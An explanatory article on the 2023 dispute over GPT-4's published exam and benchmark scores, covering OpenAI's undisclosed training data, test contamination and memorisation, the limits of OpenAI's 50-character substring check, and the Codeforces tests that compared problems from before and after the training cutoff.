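# Disputed GPT-4 benchmark results and suspicions of test contamination in 2023

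## GPT-4's published scores and what OpenAI left out

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023 as the successor to GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. On the same day, OpenAI published the 98-page *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), with GPT-4's results on about forty examinations and benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score and compare models. OpenAI did not describe how it had assembled the text from which GPT-4 learned, so outsiders could not check whether that text included the test questions or answers. Researchers argued for much of 2023 over which scores to believe.

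### The scores

OpenAI reported at the top of its launch page that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing examination for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. The press reported this immediately. *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4* (Guzman, 2023), published in Fortune the same afternoon, led with the standardised tests, including the bar exam. Five of the results give a fair idea of the range.

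| Test | What it consists of | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | Multiple-choice questions, essays and practical legal writing tasks | 298 of 400 (about the 90th percentile) | 213 of 400 (about the 10th) |
| LSAT | Admission test for American law schools, on reading and reasoning | 163 (about the 88th percentile) | 149 (about the 40th) |
| MMLU | Some 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects | 86.4% | 70.0% |
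| HumanEval | Short programming tasks in the language Python | 67.0% | 48.1% |
| Codeforces rating | Problems from programming contests on the website Codeforces | 392 (below the 5th percentile) | 260 (below the 5th) |

A percentile here is the share of human test-takers who scored lower. OpenAI estimated these figures, since GPT-4 never sat an official exam. For most exams, the company used the latest publicly available official papers or practice papers from 2022–2023 study books it bought. Before each multiple-choice question, it showed the model a few solved questions from a similar exam. Hired graders marked the formal essays. OpenAI then converted the raw marks to each exam's own scale, as nearly as published methods allowed, and looked up the percentile in published score distributions. Staff of Casetext, a legal technology company, and Stanford University's CodeX centre, rather than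 OpenAI, ran the bar exam test.

Machine-learning researchers created MMLU and HumanEval to evaluate language models. The HumanEval figure is the share of problems for which the model's program worked. The Codeforces figure is a rating like a chess player's, which rises or falls with results against rated opponents. OpenAI calculated it by giving GPT-4 ten recent contests of about six problems each, with ten attempts at every problem, and simulating each contest 100 times. The model solved nothing in about half of the simulations, which lowered its average rating to 392.

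OpenAI's initial published results for GPT-4 included poor scores as well as good ones. The model scored 5, the top mark, on the Advanced Placement biology exam and 2 on the English literature exam. American secondary-school pupils take these exams for university credit. On Leetcode, a website of programming exercises, GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy problems and 3 of 45 hard ones.

### What OpenAI withheld, and why

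The passage that caused the controversy is on the second page of the technical report. In it, OpenAI cites "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4" as its reasons for withholding details of the model's training method, dataset construction, computing power, hardware, design, and size.

OpenAI disclosed little about GPT-4's training data. It said the model had learned from publicly available material, "such as internet data", and from material licensed from other firms. On the launch page, it described a "web-scale corpus" that included correct and incorrect solutions to mathematical problems. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had deliberately included practice questions from two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM-8K, and that parts of a third benchmark, BIG-bench, had got into the training data by accident, so it left BIG-bench out of its results.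 The vast majority of the initial training data dated from September 2021 or earlier, but according to a footnote, both the initial data and the data for later fine-tuning contained "a small amount of more recent data". An exam paper from 2022 was therefore probably, but not certainly, absent from GPT-4's training data.

Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data company Nomic AI, posted the passage on Twitter on the day of the release, and his thread spread widely. His main concerns in *Calling it shut on OpenAI* (Schmidt, 2023) were bias and safe use. He argued that training data shapes what a model produces, so people who cannot inspect the data cannot judge where the model will fail. He also suspected that OpenAI had an unstated motive for secrecy, which was to make it harder for the owners of copyrighted text to sue.

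OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, answered some of this the next day in an interview with The Verge. He told Vincent, in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, that competition was then a bigger reason than safety for withholding details, but that safety would matter more as models became capable of more harm. Asked about copyright, he said that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the model's size. He did not answer when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the data. He agreed that outside study of models would help people develop safeguards, and OpenAI had promised in its report to give further technical details to some third parties of its choosing. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI had good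 reasons but did not want individual companies to make such decisions alone.

OpenAI may well have been sincere about both reasons, but they have little to do with whether the scores were right, and its secrecy removed the most direct way to check.

### Contamination, memorisation and the clean score

A benchmark is contaminated when a model's training data contains its test questions or close copies of them. Memorisation is when a model can reproduce training material, or the answers in it, without working them out. The two often occur together, but a model can train on a page without memorising it.

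Suppose a history test has 100 questions, and a revision website publishes 40 of them with the answers. A company trains a model on text from millions of websites, including this one. The model reproduces the 40 published answers and gets 30 of the other 60 questions right, so the company reports a score of 70%. The clean score, which counts only the questions that were not in the training data, is 30 out of 60, or 50%. If the website had gone up after the model's training cutoff, the date after which little or no material entered the training data, the published answers would not have helped the model.

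Someone who reads "70%" in a report usually wants to know how the model will do on a new history question. In the example, the best guess is that it would get about half of such questions right. A test score supports a guess like this only if the test questions are representative of all those the examiner might have asked, and the 40 questions from the website are not. Worse, the 70% figure looks the same whether the model recalled 40 answers or none. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, open their criticism of OpenAI, AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, with what they call the cardinal rule of machine learning: "don't test on your training data".

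They add that memorisation is a matter of degree. Even if a model's training data doesn't include a given question, it will include very similar ones because the data is so extensive, so the model can answer with less reasoning than a human candidate would need. Human candidates also practise on past papers, but they see far less text than a model trained on a sizeable part of the internet.

### Why models trained on the web are exposed

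Test questions can end up in a model's training data without anyone cheating. Researchers usually publish their benchmark questions so that others can use them, students discuss exam questions on forums, and Codeforces posts its problems and their solutions after each contest. A company that collects web text on a large scale will pick up some of this material unless it keeps it out. MMLU appeared in 2020 and HumanEval in the summer of 2021, both before GPT-4's training data cutoff.

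OpenAI had itself explained the problem three years earlier in its GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann, Ryder and colleagues, 2020). The paper named the five collections of text used to train the model, with the size of each and its share of the training mix. The largest was a filtered copy of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, at 410 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and 60% of the mix. OpenAI had tried to remove benchmark questions from the data before training, but a bug in the filter let some through, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Instead, the researchers estimated the effect by flagging every test question that shared a run of 13 words with the training data, then comparing GPT-3's score on the remaining questions with its full score.

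OpenAI's researchers flagged more than half of the questions in a quarter of the GPT-3 benchmarks they checked, but removing those questions barely changed most of the scores. Some of the flags were false alarms. The search caught over 90% of the questions in three reading tests, but when the researchers looked at examples by hand, they found only the reading passages in the training data, not the questions and answers about them. They marked two results with an asterisk as doubtful, those for the Winograd schemas and PIQA. The Winograd schemas are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, and 132 of them were in the training data. PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning, and GPT-3 scored 3 percentage points lower on the questions that weren't flagged. PIQA's test questions came out after OpenAI built its dataset, but the people who wrote them had drawn on web pages that were already in it.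 A late publication date is therefore good but incomplete protection against contamination.

Brown and colleagues also pointed out that, for any clean score, the questions left after filtering may be easier or harder than those removed. This difference could hide the effect of memorisation or be mistaken for it. They thought this unlikely to explain their results, because so many of the differences were close to zero and smaller models, which have less capacity to memorise, showed the same pattern.

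Other developers took up the practice. Two papers from Google, *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) and *GLaM* (2021), give overlap counts for many benchmarks, and the counts vary widely. In *GLaM*, 3,013 of the 3,270 questions in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, shared some text with the training data, compared with 3 of the 100 in COPA, a test of cause and effect. The other paper warns that such matching produces false positives and that the field had no settled method.

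OpenAI continued to publish overlap figures with GPT-4, covering nearly every test, based on a search of the training data for 50-character pieces of the questions. But it no longer described the data. The GPT-3 paper had at least named the collections used in training, and for an earlier model, GPT-2, outsiders had built an open imitation of OpenAI's dataset, which Schmidt's company mapped. Readers of the GPT-4 results had very little information with which to check OpenAI's percentages.

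### Three questions in one dispute

Much of the argument that followed was confused because people on both sides treated three questions as one.

OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 had seen "a minority of the problems in the exams" during training. The size of that minority is harder to establish. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) calls it extremely difficult to detect contamination from a model's behaviour when the training data is closed. The best-known indirect evidence from outsiders came early, when the programmer Horace He found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten old Codeforces problems but none of ten recent ones.

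Training on test questions does not necessarily raise a model's score. GPT-3 had trained on a substantial part of LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, but its score on the questions it had not trained on was within half a percentage point of its full score. A model may not retain what it trained on, or may be able to answer the question anyway. Proof that GPT-4 had memorised one set of problems also would not show that its scores on other sets were inflated. OpenAI based GPT-4's Codeforces rating of 392 on recent contests, so anything the model remembered from older contests did not raise that rating.

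GPT-4's exam scores also raised a question of what psychologists call construct validity, which is whether a test's results reflect the quality it is supposed to measure. A pass in the bar exam is some evidence that a person is fit to practise law, because people with the knowledge it tests tend to have other abilities that it does not test. Narayanan and Kapoor saw no reason to assume the same of a language model. They added that the bar exam gives too much weight to subject knowledge, where such models are strongest, and too little to the skills of legal practice. OpenAI's own claim was narrower than many readings of it. The company wrote of "human-level performance on various professional and academic benchmarks" but conceded in the same sentence that GPT-4 was less capable than humans in many real situations. The objection to the wider reading would hold even if GPT-4 had not been trained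 on any of the exam questions, and OpenAI reported 0% overlap between the bar exam and the training data.

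## How OpenAI checked whether GPT-4 had seen the test questions

The 0% figure for the bar exam came from a text search. OpenAI described the search in an appendix to the technical report and concluded that contamination "overall has very little effect on the reported results". Outsiders could not repeat the search, but they could work out from its description what it would find or miss, and compare the conclusion with OpenAI's own figures.

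### The substring match

OpenAI first removed all spaces and symbols from the test questions and the training data, so that differences in layout or punctuation would not hide a copy. It then searched the training data for three 50-character pieces chosen at random from each question, or for the whole question if it was shorter than 50 characters. If it found any match, it flagged the question as contaminated. Finally, it scored GPT-4 again without the flagged questions to estimate its uncontaminated score.

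Fifty characters, not counting spaces and punctuation, is ten or twelve words. For example, "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day. She eats three for breakfast" has exactly 50. This is the start of a question in GSM8K, a benchmark of primary-school word problems. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reprints the question.

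A test question that is 600 characters long after stripping contains 551 possible 50-character pieces, because a piece can start at any of the first 551 characters. If a web page in the training data reproduces the question with one letter changed near the middle, 50 of those pieces contain that letter, so a randomly drawn piece fails to match about 9% of the time. All three pieces fail about 0.07% of the time, so the check catches the copy about 99.9% of the time. In general, if a share *p* of a question's pieces occurs in the training data, the check flags the question with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)³.

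If the copy has one changed letter every 100 characters, about half of the pieces contain a change. The chance that all three do is one in eight, so the check catches about 87.5% of such copies. For a 600-character question, the exact figure is between 84% and 91%, depending on where the first change falls. If the changes leave no run of 50 characters intact, the check never catches the copy, even if a human reader would easily see the resemblance.

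In AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor called the method "brittle" and said that it would not detect a test problem whose names and numbers had been changed. Their criticism holds much better for short problems than for long ones. In the rest of Janet's problem, she bakes with four eggs and sells the remainder for $2 each. The whole problem has 221 characters, which gives 172 possible pieces. If a copy gives Janet another name and changes all four numbers, 34 of those pieces stay the same, and the check catches the copy a little under half the time. If the new name is a man's, every "she" and "her" changes too, and no piece stays the same. In a long legal or medical question, names and numbers are usually far enough apart to leave many pieces unchanged.

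The Kaitchup's *The Decontaminated Evaluation of GPT-4* describes a different weakness in the check, which affects long questions. A bar exam question may contain 1,500 possible pieces, so checking three at random leaves most of it unexamined and can miss a web page that quotes only part of it. If a page quotes 300 characters of such a question, the check flags the question only about 42% of the time. But OpenAI flagged no bar exam questions, and the chance of that would have been about 0.4% if the training data had contained passages of that length from just ten of them. If OpenAI ran the search as described, the 0% result makes it very unlikely that the training data included long verbatim passages from many of the questions. It doesn't show how many reworded versions GPT-4 had trained on.

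### The figures

OpenAI published the share of flagged questions for each test. For most exams, it also published GPT-4's separate results on flagged and unflagged questions. The table shows a selection of these figures. Exam scores are percentages of the maximum mark, and the last column uses OpenAI's term.

| Test | Questions flagged | Full score | Unflagged questions only | Flagged questions only | "Degradation" |
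|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 0% | 74.50% | 74.50% | – | – |
| LSAT (multiple choice) | 39% | 76.00% | 83.61% | 64.10% | 10.01% |
| GRE Quantitative | 35% | 82.50% | 88.46% | 71.43% | 7.23% |
| GRE Writing | 100% | 66.67% | – | 66.67% | – |
| AP English Literature (multiple choice) | 82% | 72.73% | 60.00% | 75.56% | −17.50% |
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program | 19% | 74.72% | 75.11% | 73.00% | 0.52% |
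| HumanEval | 25% | 67.0% | 65.58% | not given | −2.12% |
| MMLU | about 0.6% | 86.4% | not given | not given | not given |

The writing section of the GRE, an admission test for American graduate schools, consists of two essay prompts. OpenAI flagged both, so it could not report a score that excluded flagged prompts. For HumanEval, the published figures imply that GPT-4 scored about 71% on the flagged problems and 65.58% on the rest.

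The Kaitchup added up the exam figures and found that OpenAI had flagged 545.5 of 4,123 questions, or 13.2%. The total is approximate because OpenAI appears to have listed the maximum mark instead of the number of questions for the bar exam (400) and the American biology olympiad (150). This would also explain the half question.

OpenAI reported the lower of each exam's two scores, as it had promised. This lowered GPT-4's score by 10 points on the math section of the SAT, the American university admission test. For the version of GPT-4 that could not read images, it also lowered the GRE verbal score by one point and the AP World History score from 5 to 4. OpenAI did not apply the rule to benchmarks, so its main results list GPT-4's HumanEval score as 67.0%.

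The MMLU figure is surprisingly low. OpenAI estimated it from 1,000 random questions, so about six of them matched. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched several public collections of web text for MMLU questions, also using 50-character pieces and a sample of 1,000. They tested a piece starting at every word, while OpenAI tested three random pieces per question, and they called a question "dirty" if at least 80% of its pieces appeared in the collection. By that standard, 13.2% of the questions were dirty in the Pile, a text collection from 2020, and 27.7% in the larger DCLM-baseline. OpenAI's random sampling of pieces cannot explain the difference, because three random pieces would flag a dirty question more than 99% of the time.

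A likelier explanation is that GPT-4's training data contained fewer copies. OpenAI said it had deliberately kept one set of questions from another benchmark, HellaSwag, out of training. It may have done the same with MMLU, but it did not say. Training collections can also differ greatly in how much of a benchmark they contain. Xu and colleagues found none of HumanEval's 164 problems in either the Pile or DCLM-baseline, whereas OpenAI flagged a quarter of them.

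### Did GPT-4 do better on the flagged questions?

If GPT-4 had memorised answers, it would probably have done better on the flagged questions than on the others. It did worse on the flagged LSAT questions, getting 25 of 39 right compared with 51 of 61 unflagged ones. On the AP English Literature multiple-choice paper, it did better on the flagged questions, with 34 of 45 right compared with 6 of 10 unflagged ones.

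The "degradation" column summarises these comparisons, but OpenAI's caption wrongly defines it as the percentage on unflagged questions minus the percentage on flagged ones. For the LSAT, that would be 83.61 − 64.10, or 19.51 points. The published 10.01% is the relative change from the full score to the score on unflagged questions, calculated as (83.61 − 76.00) ÷ 76.00. The same formula gives the −17.50% for AP English Literature. A positive "degradation" therefore means GPT-4's score rose when OpenAI removed the flagged questions.

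The published "degradation" figure reasonably measures how far the flagged questions could have moved the overall score, but it is a poor measure of whether GPT-4 did better on questions it had seen, because it shrinks when few questions are flagged. On the AP Macroeconomics multiple-choice paper, for instance, GPT-4 got all four flagged questions right and 73% of the other 26. The gap is 27 points, but the degradation is only −4.68%.

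OpenAI wrote that the changes were "generally small and as often positive as negative", and its figures are consistent with this. It published a change for 33 exam papers in which it had found at least one match. Removing the flagged questions lowered the score in 17 of them, raised it in 15 and left it the same in one. If memorised answers had greatly inflated the exam scores, negative changes should have far outnumbered positive ones.

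This is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the groups are tiny. Two more right answers among the ten unflagged English Literature questions would have reversed that result. The flagged questions may also differ in difficulty from the rest, as The Kaitchup pointed out and OpenAI's researchers had warned in the GPT-3 paper. In a reading test, one passage that appears on the web can cause the check to flag every question about it. If GPT-4 is worse at questions on long passages, its score on the flagged group will be low even if it remembers some of the answers. To separate memory from difficulty, OpenAI would have needed another measure of how hard the two groups were, such as the share of human candidates who answered each question correctly, but it published no such measure.

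The Kaitchup also objected to treating GPT-4's result on the unflagged LSAT questions as an LSAT score. OpenAI extrapolated from those questions, 61% of the exam, to a score of 169 on the usual scale, compared with 163 for the full exam. No human has taken the shortened exam, so nobody knows how a 169 on it compares with a 169 on the full one.

### Essay questions newer than the training data

Some of the flags are puzzling because the questions appeared months after the training cutoff of September 2021. OpenAI used the 2022 papers for the essay and other written parts of the AP exams, and the check flagged all three English Literature questions, all three English Language questions, four of the five in US History and three of the five in World History.

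The matches have three plausible explanations. First, English and history papers quote older material, such as poems, speeches and letters. OpenAI searched for a question's accompanying text as well as the question, so a match may only mean that GPT-4 had trained on the quoted text. Second, exam boards reuse the wording of their instructions from year to year, and a stock sentence of 50 characters is enough for a match with an older paper. Third, GPT-4 may have trained on the 2022 papers, since the cutoff was not absolute and training did not finish until August 2022.

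The pattern across subjects suggests that the matches came from quotations and stock wording. All the 2022 papers were public, so if the later material had included them in any quantity, the science and economics questions should have matched too. OpenAI found no match for any of the 21 written questions in biology, calculus, economics and environmental science. OpenAI did not publish the matching passages, which would have settled the point.

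These flags probably overstate how much GPT-4 had seen, and what it had seen didn't help it much. It scored 2 out of 5 in both English exams, its worst AP results. Still, a model that has trained on critics' essays about a poem can have an advantage over a student who reads the poem for the first time in the exam.

### Unchecked data, and data included on purpose

OpenAI listed several limits of the check. A small difference in wording could hide a real match, and the search could also produce false matches. It covered only the question and any accompanying text, ignoring the answer and in some cases the multiple-choice options. A flag therefore shows that part of a question was in the training data, but not whether the answer was too. In public web text, the answer usually appears with the question. When Xu and colleagues had a language model sort the dirty questions from all 24 of their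 benchmarks, the exact question and answer appeared together in 72.5% of cases in the Pile and 82.6% in DCLM-baseline.

OpenAI's search also covered only the data from the first stage of training, in which GPT-4 learned to predict text. OpenAI did not search the data for post-training, the later stage in which people's ratings of GPT-4's answers shaped how it responded. It reasoned that this dataset was vastly smaller and so unlikely to contain any particular question.

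Later work on other models shows that a small dataset can still contain many test questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in a published post-training dataset for Olmo 3, an open language model. Olmo's developers have since corrected the mistake. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that another model's developers removed only about 0.09% of their post-training examples as contaminated, but that those examples matched 6% of the questions in the 30 benchmarks they checked.

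The gap in the check probably made little difference for GPT-4. OpenAI ran MMLU, HumanEval and the other benchmarks in that group on the model before post-training. It used the finished model for the exams, but it also compared the two versions on the multiple-choice questions, where the earlier version averaged 73.7% and the finished one 74.0%. If the post-training data had contained many exam answers, the finished model should have done noticeably better. OpenAI could not make a fair comparison on the essays because the earlier version was worse at following instructions.

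OpenAI discovered the BIG-bench contamination while running this check. BIG-bench is a large collection of tasks from many contributors, and its files carry a canary string, a code meant to help developers keep them out of training data. OpenAI did not say how much of the benchmark was in the training data. In *Added Contamination Evidence from GPT4 Tech Report using String matching on GPT-4*, the researcher Ameya Prabhu explains that when he entered the company's figures in a public database of contamination cases, he assumed the worst case and recorded BIG-bench as 100% contaminated because no number was available. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing a problem that outsiders could not have seen.

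By contrast, OpenAI deliberately included practice questions from GSM8K and MATH in the training data to improve GPT-4's mathematical reasoning. The questions came from each benchmark's training set, which is meant for developers to use, not from its test set. OpenAI used only some of them, and they made up a tiny fraction of all the training data. The check also found about 1% of the GSM8K test set in the training data. GPT-4 scored 92.0% on GSM8K, compared with 57.1% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI advised readers to treat GPT-4's score as falling between that of a model that had seen only a few examples and that of a model tuned for the benchmark.

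The check was poorly suited to catching near-copies of test questions, which a training set can contain. Yang and colleagues give an example from GSM8K. In the test question, Emil is 19, and when he turns 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. In the training question, Diane is 16, and when she turns 30 she will be half Alex's age and twice Allison's. Both ask for the sum of the other two people's current ages. The longest run of characters they share is about 23, so OpenAI's search could not have matched them. In MATH, the same researchers found reworded versions of 79 test questions, 1.6% of the total, in the training set. OpenAI did not say which training questions it held back, so it is unknown whether GPT-4 trained on these particular ones.

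### Rephrased test questions

Yang and colleagues measured how much a model could gain from training on test material that string matching misses. They used a language model such as GPT-4 to reword each test question without changing its meaning. If the new version still shared runs of words with the original, they used the model to reword it again. They then trained small open models on the reworded test sets and tested them on the originals.

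The gains were large. Llama 2, with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU, where GPT-4 had scored 86.4%. On GSM8K the same model rose from 28.7% to 95.3%. CodeLlama, a related model for programming, rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, well above GPT-4's 67.0%. Training Llama 2 on a Chinese translation of the MMLU questions and options also raised its score on the English test, to 80.9%.

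They also tested how well different checks detected the rewordings, using 100 pairs of matching questions and 100 random pairs for each of three MMLU subjects. A search for shared ten-word runs, similar to OpenAI's method, detected none of the reworded questions. Narayanan and Kapoor, in AI Snake Oil, had recommended comparing embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One such method detected most of the English rewordings but almost none of the Chinese translations. It also needs a similarity cut-off, and the best cut-off varied by subject. The most reliable method used embeddings to find the most likely matches and then had GPT-4 judge each pair.

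This proves that a string search can find nothing even when contamination is massive. It is not evidence that GPT-4 was contaminated in this way. Llama 2 was trained on the reworded MMLU test 16 times with little other material, whereas GPT-4's training data might have included a reworded question once among billions of web pages. Reworded questions do occur in ordinary data, though. Yang and colleagues found reworded versions of 31 of HumanEval's 164 problems in a sample of The Stack, a public collection of computer code.

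Spiesberger and colleagues tested a more realistic amount of contamination. They estimated from Olmo 3's data that about four in every 10,000 training examples duplicate the content of any given question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. They then rewrote half of the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles in story form, four times each. They mixed these 500 rewritten puzzles into a training set of 10,000 examples and trained three small models on it. After ten passes through the training set, these models scored 13 to 17 percentage points higher on the rewritten half than models trained without the puzzles.

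They also scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR, which they had never seen in any form. OpenAI's method of removing flagged questions corrects a score only if training on some questions doesn't change the results on the others. If training on part of a benchmark improves the results on all of it, the clean score is also too high, and the model will score about the same on flagged and unflagged questions, as GPT-4 did. The effect is not universal. When the researchers trained Olmo 3 on exact copies of half of MBPP, its score rose by 17 points on that half and by only 2 on the other. Their models were also far smaller than GPT-4, and 5% of the training examples came from a single benchmark, a far larger share than in any web-scale dataset.

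### How later checks differ

String matching remains the standard method, according to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), mainly because it is simple and works on very large datasets. The biggest change is in when developers use it. OpenAI left the matching text in GPT-4's training data and adjusted the scores afterwards. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how its developers searched part of their data for benchmark questions and deleted the matches before training on it. They concentrated on the later stages of training because earlier research suggested that models memorise most near the end. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a search of all the model's training data for eight-word runs from 208 benchmarks, after which the developers removed the matches for the 18 benchmarks on which they report results. Deleting the text first lets developers use the whole exam, without having to interpret a score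 based on only 61% of the LSAT. It does not remove reworded questions, and the K2-Horizon developers acknowledge that their search misses paraphrases and translations.

Researchers have also moved away from OpenAI's rule that a single match is enough to count a question as contaminated. The four measures in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) each score a question's contamination from 0 to 1, and the researcher chooses the threshold above which the question counts as contaminated. An otherwise new exam question that quotes a poem would get a middling score instead of automatically counting as contaminated.

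Some developers now look for matches in meaning as well as wording. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* cites Yang and colleagues as a reason for doing so. The Nemotron developers shortlist suspicious training examples by shared text and by embeddings, and a judge model then decides which to remove. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), which covers a cybersecurity model, also describes a search for exact matches and eight-word runs followed by a search by embeddings.

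Newer checks are not always stricter than OpenAI's from 2023. Spiesberger and colleagues tested several developers' methods on pairs from Olmo 3's data in which a training example had the same content as a test question. OpenAI's 50-character match caught 6.52% of the pairs for Codeforces problems and 0.27% of those for MBPP, which were low rates but the highest of any single method in the comparison. The procedure Anthropic published for its 2025 model Claude Opus 4.5 caught 0.78% and 0.04%.

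The researchers interpreted "the same content" broadly, which partly explains why every method did so badly. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that calculates the volume of a sphere, and they counted a three-line function that does this in another programming language as the same content. Few people would call that a leaked exam question, and a programmer who learned the formula from it would have learned something useful.

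## The Codeforces test: ten old problems solved, ten new ones failed

Only OpenAI could search GPT-4's training data, but outsiders could test the model on similar problems from before and after its training cutoff and compare the results. In March 2023, Horace He posted an informal comparison of this kind on Twitter. He had given GPT-4 some of the easiest problems on Codeforces, and it solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones.

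### The problems

Codeforces suits this kind of test because each problem has an exact date, that of its original contest, and a clear definition of success. The site runs each submitted program on a set of test cases and accepts it only if it passes them all. The site also rates problems for difficulty, from 800 to 3500 according to *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators* (2023), a later and larger study of GPT-4 on Codeforces.

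In one well-known problem rated 800, the program must determine whether a watermelon weighing a given whole number of kilograms can be cut into two pieces that each weigh an even number of kilograms. It can if the weight is even and more than 2. The program is a line or two long, and anyone who remembers the answer can write it without working it out. An old problem like this has an official explanation and many accepted programs and blog posts online.

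AI Snake Oil reports how many old and recent problems GPT-4 solved in Horace He's test, and that they were in the "easy category", but it does not list the problems or explain how he chose them. It also omits his prompts, the number of attempts he allowed, and the dates he counted as recent. The prompts and attempts could not have produced the difference if he treated both groups alike. The choice of problems matters more, because if the old ones were famous, like the watermelon problem, GPT-4 would have done better on them than on typical old problems, and the test would overstate the difference.

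### Could it have been luck?

Suppose that a problem's date made no difference to GPT-4. It solved ten of the twenty problems, and under this assumption any ten were as likely as any other ten to be the ones it solved. The number of ways to choose ten problems from twenty is

20! ÷ (10! × 10!) = 184,756.

There are 184,756 ways to choose ten problems from twenty, and only one of them picks all ten old problems. If GPT-4 had been equally likely to solve any set of ten, the chance of it solving exactly the old ones would be 1 in 184,756, or about 0.0005%.

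Selective reporting could make such a result more likely. But even if Horace He had tried a thousand such comparisons and posted only the most striking, which nothing suggests he did, the chance of finding one like it would have been only about 1 in 185. The calculation rules out luck unless he picked the problems after seeing which ones GPT-4 solved, which would invalidate it, or all the recent problems came from one or two unusually hard contests, which would weaken it.

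Ten problems are too few to measure a rate precisely, so the result does not show that GPT-4 always solved old problems and never solved new ones. A model that solves a quarter of new easy problems will fail ten in a row about 6% of the time, and a model that solves three-quarters of old ones will solve ten in a row equally often. The true gap could have been 50 percentage points instead of 100, which would still be very large.

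### The boundary in September 2021

Something that varied with the date must have caused the difference, but the results, ten old problems solved and no new ones, don't show what it was. GPT-4 may have trained on the old problems and their solutions, or the easiest problems may have become harder. More than two years passed between the end of 2020 and the test, which is plenty of time for contests to change.

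In AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor tested GPT-4 on easy problems from different times in 2021. It regularly solved problems from before 5 September but none from after 12 September. GPT-4's training cutoff was also in September 2021.

This is better evidence about the cause than Horace He's original result. Contests can become harder over two years, but they are unlikely to do so within a week. The timing also matters, because a change with an unrelated cause could have come in any month of 2021 and would have had roughly a 1 in 12 chance of falling in the month of the cutoff. However, Narayanan and Kapoor gave no counts. "Regularly" could mean nine problems out of ten or six, and nobody can repeat the calculation above for their test without knowing how many later problems they tried.

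The boundary is a little sharper than one might expect. Copies of a solution spread across the web over months and years, so a model trained on data that ends in September 2021 should have seen far fewer copies of an August solution than of one from 2015, and its results might have declined gradually through 2021. One guess is that OpenAI's data included a copy of Codeforces, or of a collection of its problems, made in early September. Another is that a model needs only a few copies to memorize a short program.

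Narayanan and Kapoor concluded from the pattern of results that GPT-4 could memorise solutions from its training data, "or at least partly memorize them", well enough to work out the parts it did not recall. A programmer who remembers only the trick in the watermelon problem still has to write the program. GPT-4 may have done the same with many old problems, combining memory with some real ability to program. They also reported, as further evidence of memorisation, that GPT-4 could link a problem's title to the contest where it had appeared.

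The two tests together are strong evidence that much of GPT-4's success on old, easy Codeforces problems came from having trained on them. They don't show how much of each solution it remembered. Both tests used only easy problems, so the results may not apply to harder ones.

### How OpenAI arrived at 392

GPT-4's official Codeforces rating of 392 came from a separate test on ten recent contests. OpenAI used the Elo method to convert the results into ratings, and described the test in two short paragraphs of an appendix.

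In the Elo method, the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other. If player A has rating *a* and player B has rating *b*, A should win a share of their games equal to

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400)).

Players with equal ratings should each win half the time, and a player with a 191-point lead should win three-quarters of the time. Players gain points when they do better than the formula predicts and lose points when they do worse.

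One contest normally changes a rating only slightly. OpenAI instead applied the adjustment for the same result repeatedly until the rating stopped changing. Suppose every human entrant is rated 1000 and GPT-4 finishes ahead of a quarter of them. Its rating would settle at about 809, because a player rated 809 is expected to beat a player rated 1000 a quarter of the time. If GPT-4 solved no problems, its rating fell to 0.

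GPT-4's average rating of 392 poorly describes how it did in any one contest. It solved nothing and got a rating of 0 in about half of the 1,000 simulations (100 for each contest), so the rest must have averaged about 784. Its best rating in a single contest was around 1300, compared with around 1000 for GPT-3.5.

OpenAI also did not name or date the ten contests. The choice could have changed the rating considerably, since Codeforces holds separate contests for stronger and weaker entrants. OpenAI did not explain what varied between the 100 simulations of a contest either, but it presumably drew at random from GPT-4's ten attempts at each problem.

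On the day of GPT-4's release, Codeforces user hxu10 (2023) wrote that even a newcomer could beat the model and that competitive programming would be one of the last obstacles for such models. In the replies, one user asked how OpenAI had found GPT-4's Codeforces rating and whether there was an account where people could read its programs. The appendix explains how OpenAI found the rating but includes no account name or programs. Another user pointed out that AlphaCode, an earlier system built for programming contests, generated many programs and discarded those that failed the problem's sample tests. That user did not know whether OpenAI had let GPT-4 do something similar, and the appendix does not make this clear.

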